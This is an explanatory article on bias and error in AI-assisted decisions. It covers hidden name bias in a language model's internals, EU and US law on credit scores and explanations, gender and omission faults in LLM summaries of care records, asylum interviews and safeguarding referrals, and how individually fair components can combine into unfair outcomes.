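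A model can also pass a fairness test on its decisions and still contain information that could make those decisions unfair. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan and location, and differed only in the applicant's name, with one name more common among Black Americans and the other among White Americans. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 approved both groups at the same rate and with the same confidence.

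The researchers then examined the model's layers, the successive steps in which it processes text. Each layer produces a long row of numbers. At every layer, they computed the average difference between the rows for the two kinds of name, and this difference grew through almost the whole model. To test whether it affected decisions, they added a multiple of it to the rows for individual applications as the model processed them. In some middle layers, this reversed nearly all the decisions. Differences from late layers, where they seemed to have no effect, also changed decisions when the researchers added them in the middle layers.

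In Gemma, pushing an application with a White-associated name towards the pattern for Black-associated names had a strong effect, while pushing in the opposite direction had a much weaker one. In another model, Qwen2.5, the second direction had the stronger effect. Tests of the decisions alone could not have revealed either asymmetry.

The experiment added 40 times the average difference to the model's internal numbers, which a bank wouldn't do by accident, so it doesn't show that these models would treat applicants unfairly in ordinary use. Two other results are closer to practice. A second language model, asked to adjust the prompt's wording, found versions that disadvantaged applicants with Black-associated names, even without an explicit request for biased outcomes. Changing fewer than 6,000 of the model's parameters also made it consistently biased. A lender that edits its prompt or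 retrains the model on its own loans should therefore repeat the fairness test.

Tripathy and Buckmann warn that bias may also pass from a language model into the conventional model that uses its output. Their results suggest that the risk depends on what the lender extracts. A yes-or-no answer from Gemma carried no detectable trace of the name, but Gemma's internal numbers did, and some text-based default models use such numbers as features. A conventional model could learn to use the trace if it helped predict past defaults. The researchers did not test this, but the proxy test above would detect it.

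### SCHUFA: when is a score a decision?

When one company computes a score and another acts on it, the law has to settle who is responsible for the decision. The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which involved the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA computed its score with statistical methods, and the judgment does not mention language models, but the arrangement would be the same if a language model produced the score.

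A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

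OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice whether the score itself was such a decision or whether only the bank's refusal was.

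In its judgment of 7 December 2023, the Court considered three conditions. First, there must be a decision, a term the Court read broadly enough to include calculating a score. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that the score did. Third, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. On the third condition, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. It concluded that computing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract.

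Much of the court's reasoning concerns a gap that the opposite ruling would have left. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have escaped the rules on automated decisions, although its score largely determined the result. The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, and OQ could not have got it from either company. SCHUFA would not have owed it because it would have made no decision, and the bank could not have supplied it because a bank generally doesn't know how the agency computed the score.

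Credit scores can still be lawful under the ruling. An automated decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract, if national or EU law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided such authorisation, because the relevant paragraph regulates the use of scores but not their creation. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

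It also left open how heavily a decision must rely on a score to count as relying on it "strongly". The question it received already assumed strong reliance, so it had no reason to set a minimum. The finding about "almost all cases" is a poor guide when a score is one input among several. Suppose a bank refuses 190 of 200 applicants with a low score, but 150 of the 190 also fail a separate affordability rule. The score then made the difference for only 40 people. A lawyer who counts refusals and one who asks whether a better score would have changed them could reach opposite conclusions about whether the bank relies strongly on the score.

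The test also makes an upstream company's legal position depend on how its customers use its output. If a bank refuses everyone below a certain score, the agency makes a decision under Article 22 when it computes an applicant's score. If another bank treats the same score as a minor factor, the agency may not be making a decision, although it does the same thing for both banks. In a longer pipeline, one company's language model might score a loan description, an agency might add that to its own score, and a bank might act on the total. The judgment does not settle whether the company with the language model has then made a decision. The answer presumably depends on how strongly the agency's score draws on the description.

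### What a refused applicant can find out

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her only a complex formula would not. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

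This kind of explanation works well for a variable such as income, where the company can say "with €300 more a month, you would have passed". It is harder for a feature derived from text, because telling applicants that a better description score would have helped is not much use if they don't know what lowered it. The company could rerun the text model with a sentence removed and report the change, but only if it has access to that model. A list of suspicious words would not be enough either, because Wu and colleagues found that a word's effect on the prediction depended on its context.

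US law puts the duty to explain on the lender. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of their right to request them. It cannot just state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and to state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it. SCHUFA made a similar argument, that the lender makes the decision, and lost.

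In principle, the American approach avoids the gap that worried the Court of Justice, because the lender must give reasons no matter who computed the score. A lender that buys a text-derived score has to find out enough about it to give those reasons. "Your loan description received a poor risk score" names a factor, but it is barely more specific than the explanation the rules already reject.

### What bank supervisors ask about connected models

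Applicants see only their own refusals, but bank supervisors can examine the whole system. US supervisors addressed the risks of connected models in 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7). It told banks to consider the risk from their models in aggregate as well as individually. Aggregate risk included interactions and dependencies among models, and reliance on shared data or assumptions. The guidance also told banks to evaluate how a model's results affect other models that use them as inputs.

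In April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the point about interactions almost word for word but omits the sentence about models that use other models' results.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions among models count towards aggregate risk | Yes | Yes |
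| Banks should evaluate effects on other models that use the results | Yes | Not included |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |
| Banks mainly concerned | All, in proportion to their use of models | Those with over $30 billion in assets |

The agencies left out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they consider both new and fast-changing. They also excluded simple fixed rules. These exclusions split a credit pipeline oddly. A risk score from a classifier like BERT is in scope but a personality trait from ChatGPT is not, even if the same model uses both to predict default. That model is in scope, but a fixed cut-off that turns its prediction into a refusal may not be.

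A bank that follows the guidance should still notice some problems, because the quality of a model's inputs is part of that model's risk. The guidance also covers vendor models, and it acknowledges that a bank may not receive their code, data or methods. But it is not enforceable, and the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for not following it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

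The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and announced plans for a public request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Without waiting for formal rules, supervisors had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group of the state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

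The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the US government's new term for AI in general. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and explicitly includes credit decisions. It rates a system's risk more by the consequences of failure than by technical sophistication, so a simple program that can start transactions could be rated riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

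Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists interdependencies as one of the factors a bank may consider when it classifies a use of AI. It says the framework creates no new expectations for banks and leaves their legal duties unchanged, which would include the duty to give reasons for a refusal. The framework is weaker than the 2011 guidance on connected models. The OCC suggests that identifying how risk spreads from AI to other parts of a bank may help, but says this implies no requirement to aggregate that risk. An examiner can therefore ask how a language model's score affects a default model, but the bank has no specific instruction to have tested that effect.

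## Summaries as the basis for decisions

An official can see at once whether the sentences in a summary make sense. It is harder to judge whether they represent the original document fairly, and for some faults it is impossible without reading the original. Because it consists of ordinary sentences, a summary still looks easier to judge than a credit score, which gives a bank very little information about how the agency reached it.

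### Four faults

Suppose a woman writes to the grant office that her employer cut her hours in May, that she has paid her rent late twice since then, and that she must repay a £600 loan by Friday. The summary of her letter could go wrong in four ways.

| Fault | In the summary | How a caseworker could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | "She lost her job in May" | Look for that claim in the letter |
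| Omission | Nothing about the loan | Read the whole letter |
| Changed emphasis | Three lines on the late rent, half a line on her hours | Compare the space each point gets |
| Changed tone | "She claims that her hours were cut" | Compare the wording |

A language model can invent claims, often called hallucinations, because it writes new text. In a comment on asylum law, Johari (2026) contrasts this with a search tool, which only brings up existing passages. A caseworker can at least look for an invented claim, and a reference to the right page makes the search quick.

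When a summary omits something, nothing in it prompts the reader to check. If two letters differ only in that one mentions a loan, and the summariser leaves out loans, both letters get the same summary. If the loan should change the decision, a caseworker who sees only the summaries will get one of the two wrong, however carefully they read.

Caseworkers can't reliably catch omissions by opening a letter only when its summary looks odd. Suppose 400 of an office's 10,000 summaries omit a decisive fact, and caseworkers open the 1,000 letters whose summaries seem most doubtful. If the omissions leave no trace in the summaries, caseworkers will open only about 40 of the 400 affected letters, the same as if they had picked at random. Fixed headings can help, because an entry such as "Debts: none mentioned" prompts a question, but they only cover facts the designers anticipated.

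Every summary leaves something out, so whether an omission is a fault depends on the decision the summary is used for. An applicant's loan may be irrelevant to a heating grant but decide whether they get an emergency payment. Without information about which decision the caseworker faces, a summariser can't reliably separate relevant details from irrelevant ones.

### Care records for women and men

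*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) is the most detailed test of such faults on real case files. It used records from a London local authority in which social workers had described older people's needs. Rickman had Llama 3, a language model from Meta, rewrite each description with the person's gender swapped, so that an 87-year-old Mrs Smith with reduced mobility became an otherwise identical Mr Smith.

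Rickman removed texts that can't be swapped sensibly, such as those that mention a mastectomy or domestic violence. Rickman also discarded any pair whose two versions differed in the number of sentences or in the number of words per sentence, apart from gendered words. This left 617 pairs. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, BART and T5, dated from 2019, and the other two, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, from 2024. Because both versions of a record contained the same facts, any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the summariser.

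Rickman compared the summaries by counting individual words, counting words belonging to four themes, and scoring the sentiment of each sentence with classifiers. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference between women and men on any of these measures. Gemma's showed the clearest differences.

| Theme words in the summaries | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
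| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma's summaries used about 5% more physical-health words and 8% more mental-health words for men than for women. The wording for men was also more direct. "Unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women, while "complex" appeared 167 and 105 times. Gemma described a man as having a "complex medical history" but a woman with the same conditions as having a "medical history". In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications".

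Nearly all of this was omission and changed emphasis. Rickman checked every summary for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, where a term appeared in the summary but not in the original record. Testing only for invented diagnoses would have revealed no problems with Gemma.

The older models' summaries differed less by gender overall but sometimes included different facts for men and women. In one pair, T5 described the man as fine and the woman as dishevelled, with dirty clothes. BART added to one woman's summary that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", a statement missing from the man's. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, too few uses for the difference to be statistically significant. Rickman points out that a single such sentence could still affect how a professional treats that woman.

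Sentiment scores alone don't show who a summariser's output could harm, because that depends on how the summaries are used. Gemma's summaries of women were slightly more positive than its summaries of men. Councils allocate care by need, so a more positive summary could get a woman less help, even though the scores seem to favour her. In a pipeline that used negative wording to identify difficult clients, the same difference could work against men.

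Rickman planned to use three sentiment classifiers and first tested each on the original pairs. One, based on a small model called DistilBERT, gave significantly different scores to texts that were identical apart from gender. Rickman dropped it because its bias would have mixed with any bias in the summaries. An agency that used such a classifier in a pipeline could get a gender gap even if the summariser were unbiased. The scores from the two classifiers that passed this check were barely correlated (0.09), so the theme and word counts are better evidence than the sentiment scores.

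The study did not measure care decisions. Rickman expects summaries like Gemma's to influence how urgent a case seems, and expects that meeting the person would correct some of that influence but probably not all. This is plausible, but a 5% gap in word counts can't be converted into hours of care. The records were short (500 words at most), and both 2024 models were small and are now old. Llama 3's good result may not hold for other material, since Rickman cites a study that found more gender bias in its summaries of Wikipedia content. The firmest conclusion is that two models of similar size and age behaved very differently on the same files, so an agency should run this test on the model it intends to use.

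### How often tone and emphasis change

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, tested summaries of 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. A language model labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. Averaged over four models and both kinds of text, the two labels differed in 21.86% of cases, with a range of 14.5% to 34.5%.

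Only about 1.5% of summaries turned a positive text negative or a negative one positive. The other changes were to or from neutral. In summaries of reviews, the changes mostly removed praise. In the interviews, 9% to 13% of summaries turned a negative text neutral, and 7% to 9% turned a neutral text negative. Some of these changes probably come from the labelling model, because a borderline text could get either label. Even so, losing tone matters when it carries information. For example, a desperate letter could get lower priority if its summary is neutral.

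Alessa and colleagues measured emphasis by splitting each original into thirds and calculating how closely the summary resembled each part. On average, summaries were slightly closer to the beginning, and 5.94% were clearly closer to the first third than to the middle. Favouring the beginning is often harmless in news, where important facts tend to come first, but someone asking for help may start with an apology and not mention the eviction notice until the last page. One of the more successful remedies was to summarise each third separately, with an equal share of the length, and join the parts.

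The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may do better. The researchers also assumed, without testing it, that changed wording affects readers. The assumption has some support, since psychologists have long known that rewording the same options changes what people choose. But this may not hold for a trained official who has the full file on the same screen.

### The asylum pilot

The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, has come closest to testing summaries on real decisions. Its caseworkers interview asylum seekers and decide whether they qualify as refugees. Interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and the Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) tool uses a language model to condense them.

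The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week phases in 2024. Sixty caseworkers used the AI summary tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, with a comparison group of 15 each time. Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

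Caseworkers with the summary tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies that the task took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Assessors reviewed a sample of decisions and judged a similar proportion to be sound in both groups. They did not attribute any of the unsound decisions to the tool. None of the caseworkers interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions.

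This is the best available evidence that summaries do no harm, but it is weak. The specialists had already removed the faulty summaries, so the pilot could not show what happens when a caseworker receives one. The pilot was also small. Even if assessors had reviewed all 429 cases and about half had ended in a grant of asylum, a difference of up to 11 percentage points between the groups could easily have been due to chance. The interviews add little about omissions, because caseworkers can't say how an omission affected them if they never noticed it. A trial that gave caseworkers the same file with and without a summary would be more informative.

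The survey of users was also small. Twenty-six caseworkers responded after the first phase, and the Home Office excluded the second phase's responses because there were only six. The 23% who were not fully confident in the summaries were therefore about six people. While 77% felt that the summary helped them understand a case quickly, only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. Byline Times (2025) cites a report by the news outlet Context that half of the caseworkers who tested the tool had received incorrect information from it. The published evaluation does not include that figure.

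The summaries contained no references to the transcript. The designers left references out to keep the pilot technically simple, and some caseworkers told interviewers that this reduced the time they saved. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises official information about claimants' home countries. It gives references, and caseworkers have to open the full document to use it in a decision. They reported that the tool provided enough information and references for 82% of queries, but this figure measures satisfaction, and the Home Office published no independent count of the tool's errors.

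### After the rollout

The Home Office gave ACS to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. In October, the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group published *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The report identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and bases its findings on ministers' letters, freedom of information requests and answers to members of Parliament.

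Between April and July, Home Office specialists checked 203 AI summaries of asylum interviews. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports from the department's disclosure that 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. There is no published explanation for the other 19. Specialists checked 56 summaries a second time and failed 30, or 15% of the original sample. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* gives the same figures from the Open Rights Group's full report.

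| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of summaries checked | All | About 0.3% |
| Grounds for rejection | Inaccurate, or information missing | Not useful for getting oriented in the case, or low factual consistency |
| Rejected | 9% | 22% at the first review, 15% at the second |

Open Rights Group concludes that the error rate has risen since the pilot. That may be true, but the two checks used different criteria, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. The live check may be more lenient about omissions. According to Illingworth, specialists score a summary on five criteria, including whether it leaves out the most important facts from the interview. A low score on that criterion alone can't fail a summary. Specialists could still fail it as not useful, but the published figures don't show how often an omission led them to do so.

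The share of 0.3% is also an estimate. The number of summaries is not public, so the figure divides the 203 checks by the roughly 70,000 cases that the department handled over four months. The small share matters little for estimating the overall failure rate. If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the true failure rate at first review is probably between 17% and 28%, whether the tool wrote 10,000 summaries or 70,000. But the sample is too small to show whether summaries are worse for a particular nationality or for interviews through an interpreter. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns about interpreted interviews in particular, because language models learn mostly from English-language and Western sources.

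The small share also means that almost every faulty summary reaches a caseworker. In the pilot, the faulty summaries that specialists caught did not. Caseworkers can report problems to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. This low number doesn't show that the summaries are good. Busy people rarely report faults, and caseworkers would also send few reports if most faults were omissions they hadn't noticed.

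### Do caseworkers still read the transcript?

The Home Office's main defence is that a person decides every claim. A spokesperson quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) said the tools only help trained caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information, and that the department had committed to publishing updated evaluations. Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament in April that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Quality checks on decisions include whether the caseworker considered every supporting document.

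If caseworkers follow that rule, an omission in the summary does limited damage, because they will find the missing fact in the transcript. Illingworth doubts that they can follow the rule and still save time. The 23 minutes were spent reviewing the transcript, so Illingworth argues that caseworkers save time only to the extent that the summary replaces that review.

The argument has force, but another explanation is possible. A caseworker may return to a case weeks after the interview and need to recall what it was about. The Home Office designed the tool partly for this, and pilot users described the summary as a refresher. Someone who knows the outline may also read the same 50 pages faster. The published results report minutes, not pages read, so they fit either explanation. Even a caseworker who reads everything may read it differently after a summary, since people often give extra weight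 to what they see first.

It is also unclear whether the tool speeds up the system as a whole. Open Rights Group calculated that average monthly asylum decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. Staffing, policy and the mix of claims all affect these figures, so they don't show that the tool slowed anyone down, only that saving 23 minutes on one task need not produce faster decisions. The borders inspector, an independent watchdog, has asked Open Rights Group for more information while planning next year's inspections, according to a campaigner at the group quoted by Bot Mutiny.

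### What claimants can see and correct

The claimant is best placed to notice an omission, because they know what they said in the interview. They can correct the interview record, but they never see the summary. Illingworth reports that Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris as minister, confirmed in August 2026 that claimants "are not specifically told" about the use of AI in their case. Norris had earlier told Parliament that the department gives claimants no details of its processes or tools, and that AI had not changed this.

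*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, argues that this is probably unlawful. According to the opinion, procedural fairness gives claimants a right to know how the Home Office uses AI in their case and to receive the output. It also concludes that a summary breaches data protection law if it contains inaccurate personal data that the claimant can't see and correct. If a caseworker relies on a summary that omits relevant evidence, the decision itself may be open to challenge because the caseworker failed to consider that evidence.

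This legal opinion does not have the authority of a court ruling, and a campaign group that wants to ban AI from immigration decisions paid for it. The lawyers worked from public information in March 2026, before the full rollout. One concern was that they found no clear guidance that caseworkers should consider all the original material. Norris's statement the following month partly addresses this, but the lawyers also wanted technical measures and audits to confirm that caseworkers do so.

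If claimants were given the summary, many would need a translation, and caseworkers would have to wait for replies and deal with disputes over wording. But a summary is far shorter than the transcript, which claimants can already correct, and their corrections would give the Home Office a much larger sample of errors than 203.

### Compared with what?

People also write bad summaries, so an error rate of 9% or 22% may be less alarming than it sounds. Rickman cites research in which language models summarised clinical text better than medical experts. The Home Office has published no error rate for summaries written by caseworkers, and the legal opinion criticises it for not explaining what standard it measures the tool against.

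The right baseline for judging a machine's summary depends on what the summary replaces. A caseworker who writes their own notes has read the transcript and may remember a detail that the notes leave out, but someone who starts from a machine's summary has no such memory. In social care, however, a summary may replace very little reading. Rickman notes that electronic care records often span decades, too much for staff to read in full, and that people have come to avoidable harm because workers didn't know about important details in them.

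Suppose a tool includes a vital fact in 85% of its summaries, and staff read nothing else. If the staff are hurried care workers who used to find such facts half the time, the tool is a large improvement. If they are asylum caseworkers who used to read the whole transcript and find such facts 95% of the time, the tool triples the share of facts they miss, from 5% to 15%. Researchers can measure the 85% by testing the summariser, but they can learn the other two rates only by studying how staff worked before.

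### Safeguarding referrals

The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) recently began giving summaries to another group of officials, its caseworkers. DBS keeps lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. Employers must refer someone to DBS in certain circumstances, and a caseworker decides what happens next. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) describes the summarisation tool, based on the transparency record that DBS published in October 2026.

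Three models process each referral. One describes the images in the file in words. A second turns text into numbers that reflect its meaning, which helps the system find relevant passages. The third, an open-weight model from OpenAI, writes a summary that cites the source document for each point. Caseworkers see the summary when they first open the case at triage, the initial look at a referral. About 16 caseworkers handle some 1,200 cases a month.

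The references improve on the asylum pilot because a caseworker can check any point quickly. Automated checks also compare the summary with the passages the search found. But neither would reveal that the search had missed a page. As Illingworth points out, a summary with that omission could agree perfectly with the passages behind it, pass both checks and contain only working references.

A page that the summary misses might contain the explanation that clears a teaching assistant, or the earlier complaint that makes a pattern visible. A missed explanation can still come to light later, because DBS sends anyone it is minded to bar the information it relies on and gives them eight weeks to respond. No similar letter goes out when a case closes at triage, so a wrongly closed case is less likely to be discovered. According to the DBS guide to referrals, the initial assessment includes checking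 for evidence that the person engaged in relevant conduct or presents a risk of harm. A summary that omitted such evidence could make a case appear to fall short.

DBS lists both omissions and over-reliance by caseworkers as risks. Its measures against over-reliance include training, quality checks and a rule that caseworkers must review the source material. They have some time for this, since each handles 75 cases a month, or roughly two hours per case if they do nothing else. DBS tested the tool on invented data, 15 redacted training cases and about 140 real ones, but it has not published an accuracy figure. The real cases are also too few to detect rare failures reliably. If the tool missed decisive evidence in one case in 200, a test of 140 cases would have about an even chance of including no such case.

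### Notes that become the record

Caseworkers at DBS and the Home Office can go back to the original documents, but that may not be possible when a language model writes the first record of an event. According to Rickman, care services in the UK and the US already use language models to turn audio transcripts of care visits and meetings into notes, because documentation takes up more staff time than any other task.

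If the service deletes the recording, the note becomes the only account of the conversation. The social worker who was there can correct it, but their memory fades, and approving a fluent draft takes less effort than writing one. A colleague who opens the file a year later has nothing to compare it with. If the note left out that an elderly man seemed afraid of his son, every later summary of the file will too, whether a person or another model writes it. The social worker should therefore check the note on the day of the visit, looking specifically for omissions, and the service should keep the recording or transcript long enough to test a sample of notes against it.

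## Why fair components can make an unfair system

An agency could test every model in a pipeline for bias, fix each one until it treats two groups equally, and still produce unequal decisions. Suppose applicants for a grant must pass an identity check and an income check. In both groups, each check passes 80 of every 100 eligible applicants and wrongly rejects the other 20. In group A, the two checks reject the same people. In group B, passing one check does not change an applicant's chance of passing the other. The agency therefore approves 80 of every 100 eligible applicants in group A but, on average, only 64 in group B.

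| Per 100 eligible applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the identity check | 80 | 80 |
| Pass the income check | 80 | 80 |
| Pass both | 80 | 64 |
| Pass at least one | 80 | 96 |

The system approves 80% of eligible applicants in group A and 64% in group B. If the agency instead accepted anyone who passed at least one check, group A would be worse off, with 80% of its eligible applicants approved compared with 96% in group B. Testing each check separately could not reveal either gap, because both gaps depend on how often the checks make errors on the same applicants.

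Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz (2025), in *Fairness under Competition*, describe how a gap in access to loans could arise between two groups of borrowers. Two lenders have plenty of data on the first group, and each trains its own model for it. Both have too little data on the second group, so they buy the same model from another company. Suppose every model wrongly rejects 20% of the people who would repay, and the lenders' own models make their mistakes independently. A borrower needs only one offer, so people in the first group who are wrongly rejected by one lender can try the other, and 96% of the group's creditworthy borrowers get a loan. In the second group, both lenders wrongly reject the same people, so only 80% of creditworthy borrowers get one.

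If both models wrongly reject a share *β* of qualified people, the gap is

*β*(1 − *β*) × |*ρ*₁ − *ρ*₂|,

where *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ are the correlations between the two models' results among qualified people in each group. Here that is 0.2 × 0.8 × |0 − 1| = 0.16. The same formula gives the gap when people must pass both checks. The gap can never exceed *β* if *β* is at most a half, so more accurate models limit the damage.

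### Two definitions of fairness

The example uses a definition called equal opportunity, under which qualified people pass at the same rate in every group:

Pr(pass | qualified, group A) = Pr(pass | qualified, group B).

An organisation can measure this if it knows who was qualified. But the definition concerns averages, so it allows two similar people in the same group to be treated very differently.

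Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and four co-authors proposed in 2011, requires similar people to have similar chances. Let *p*(*u*) be the chance that person *u* gets the favourable outcome, and let *D*(*u*, *v*) measure, from 0 to 1, how much *u* and *v* differ in ways that matter for the task. A decision rule is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

|*p*(*u*) − *p*(*v*)| ≤ *D*(*u*, *v*).

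If two applicants differ by 0.1 according to *D*, their chances can be 0.5 and 0.6 but not 0.5 and 0.7. The main obstacle to using the definition in practice is that someone has to supply *D*. The definition also rules out most fixed cut-offs, because two nearly identical people on either side of a cut-off have chances of 0 and 1.

### Tasks that compete for the same person

In *Fairness Under Composition* (2018), Dwork and Ilvento proved the first general results on combining individually fair rules. Their main example is a web page with room for one advertisement. A seller of household goods and an employer both want the space, and the seller always outbids the employer.

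Suppose Ana and Beth are equally qualified for the job, so the employer bids for each of them with probability 0.5. Beth is more likely to buy household goods, so the seller bids for her with probability 0.6 and for Ana with probability 0.2. Both advertisers are individually fair, provided that *D* for household goods is at least 0.4. The employer's advertisement appears only when the seller doesn't bid:

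- Ana sees it with probability (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.40.
- Beth sees it with probability (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.20.

In general, if two people have the same chance *p*′ for the lower-priority task and chances *p*(*u*) and *p*(*v*) for the preferred one, their final chances for the lower-priority task differ by *p*′ × |*p*(*u*) − *p*(*v*)|. This gap is above zero whenever *p*′ is above zero and the preferred task treats the two people differently. The gap is central to Dwork and Ilvento's proof that, for any two tasks where *D* takes values between 0 and 1 for some pairs, fair rules exist that become unfair when they compete, however the system settles conflicts (Theorem 1). For example, tossing a coin whenever both advertisers bid would still give Ana a 0.45 chance of seeing the job and Beth a 0.35 chance.

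Fair models can produce unfair results in an office that lets each letter join only one queue. If one model sends letters about debt to the debt team before the housing team's model reads them, people in debt are less likely to get housing help than others with the same housing need.

Adjusting for a group average can hide unfairness within the group. Suppose sellers bid heavily to advertise to new mothers, and an employer notices that too few women see its job advertisement. It bids more for all women and reaches more of those without children, but is still outbid for new mothers. Women now see the advertisement as often as men do, but new mothers rarely see it, and the employer may have no data on who is a parent.

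A component that looks unfair can also make the system fair. If the employer always bid for Beth but kept its bid for Ana at 0.5, each would see the job with probability 0.40. A test of the employer's rule alone would show a large bias against Ana, who is as qualified as Beth. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly notes that small amounts of unfairness can add up when several systems decide independently, but may cancel out if developers design the systems to work together.

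### Combining checks with "and" and "or"

Several decisions often combine into one outcome that matters. For most college applicants, that outcome is getting at least one place. Suppose two applicants differ by 0.4 in qualification, and every college admits the stronger one with probability 0.5 and the weaker one with probability 0.1. Each college is individually fair, but the gap between the applicants' chances of getting at least one place depends on how many colleges they apply to.

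| Colleges | Stronger applicant | Weaker applicant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

With two to eight colleges, the gap exceeds the permitted 0.4. With more, it shrinks because almost everyone gets in somewhere. Dwork and Ilvento also proved that an "or" combination stays fair if every rule is fair and gives everyone a chance of at least a half. For example, applicants with chances of 0.9 and 0.5 at each of two colleges have chances of 0.99 and 0.75 of getting into at least one, a gap of 0.24.

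The same chances produce an unfair result when people must pass both checks. The stronger applicant succeeds with probability 0.81 and the weaker one with probability 0.25, a gap of 0.56. Whether fair checks make a fair system therefore depends on the rule that combines them, which a different team may control.

Risk flags are usually rare, so an "or" rule, which sends anyone with at least one flag to review, tends to widen the gaps between applicants. If one applicant has a 5% chance of a false flag on each of two independent checks and another has a 10% chance, their chances of getting at least one false flag are 9.75% and 19%. The gap grows from 5 percentage points to 9.25.

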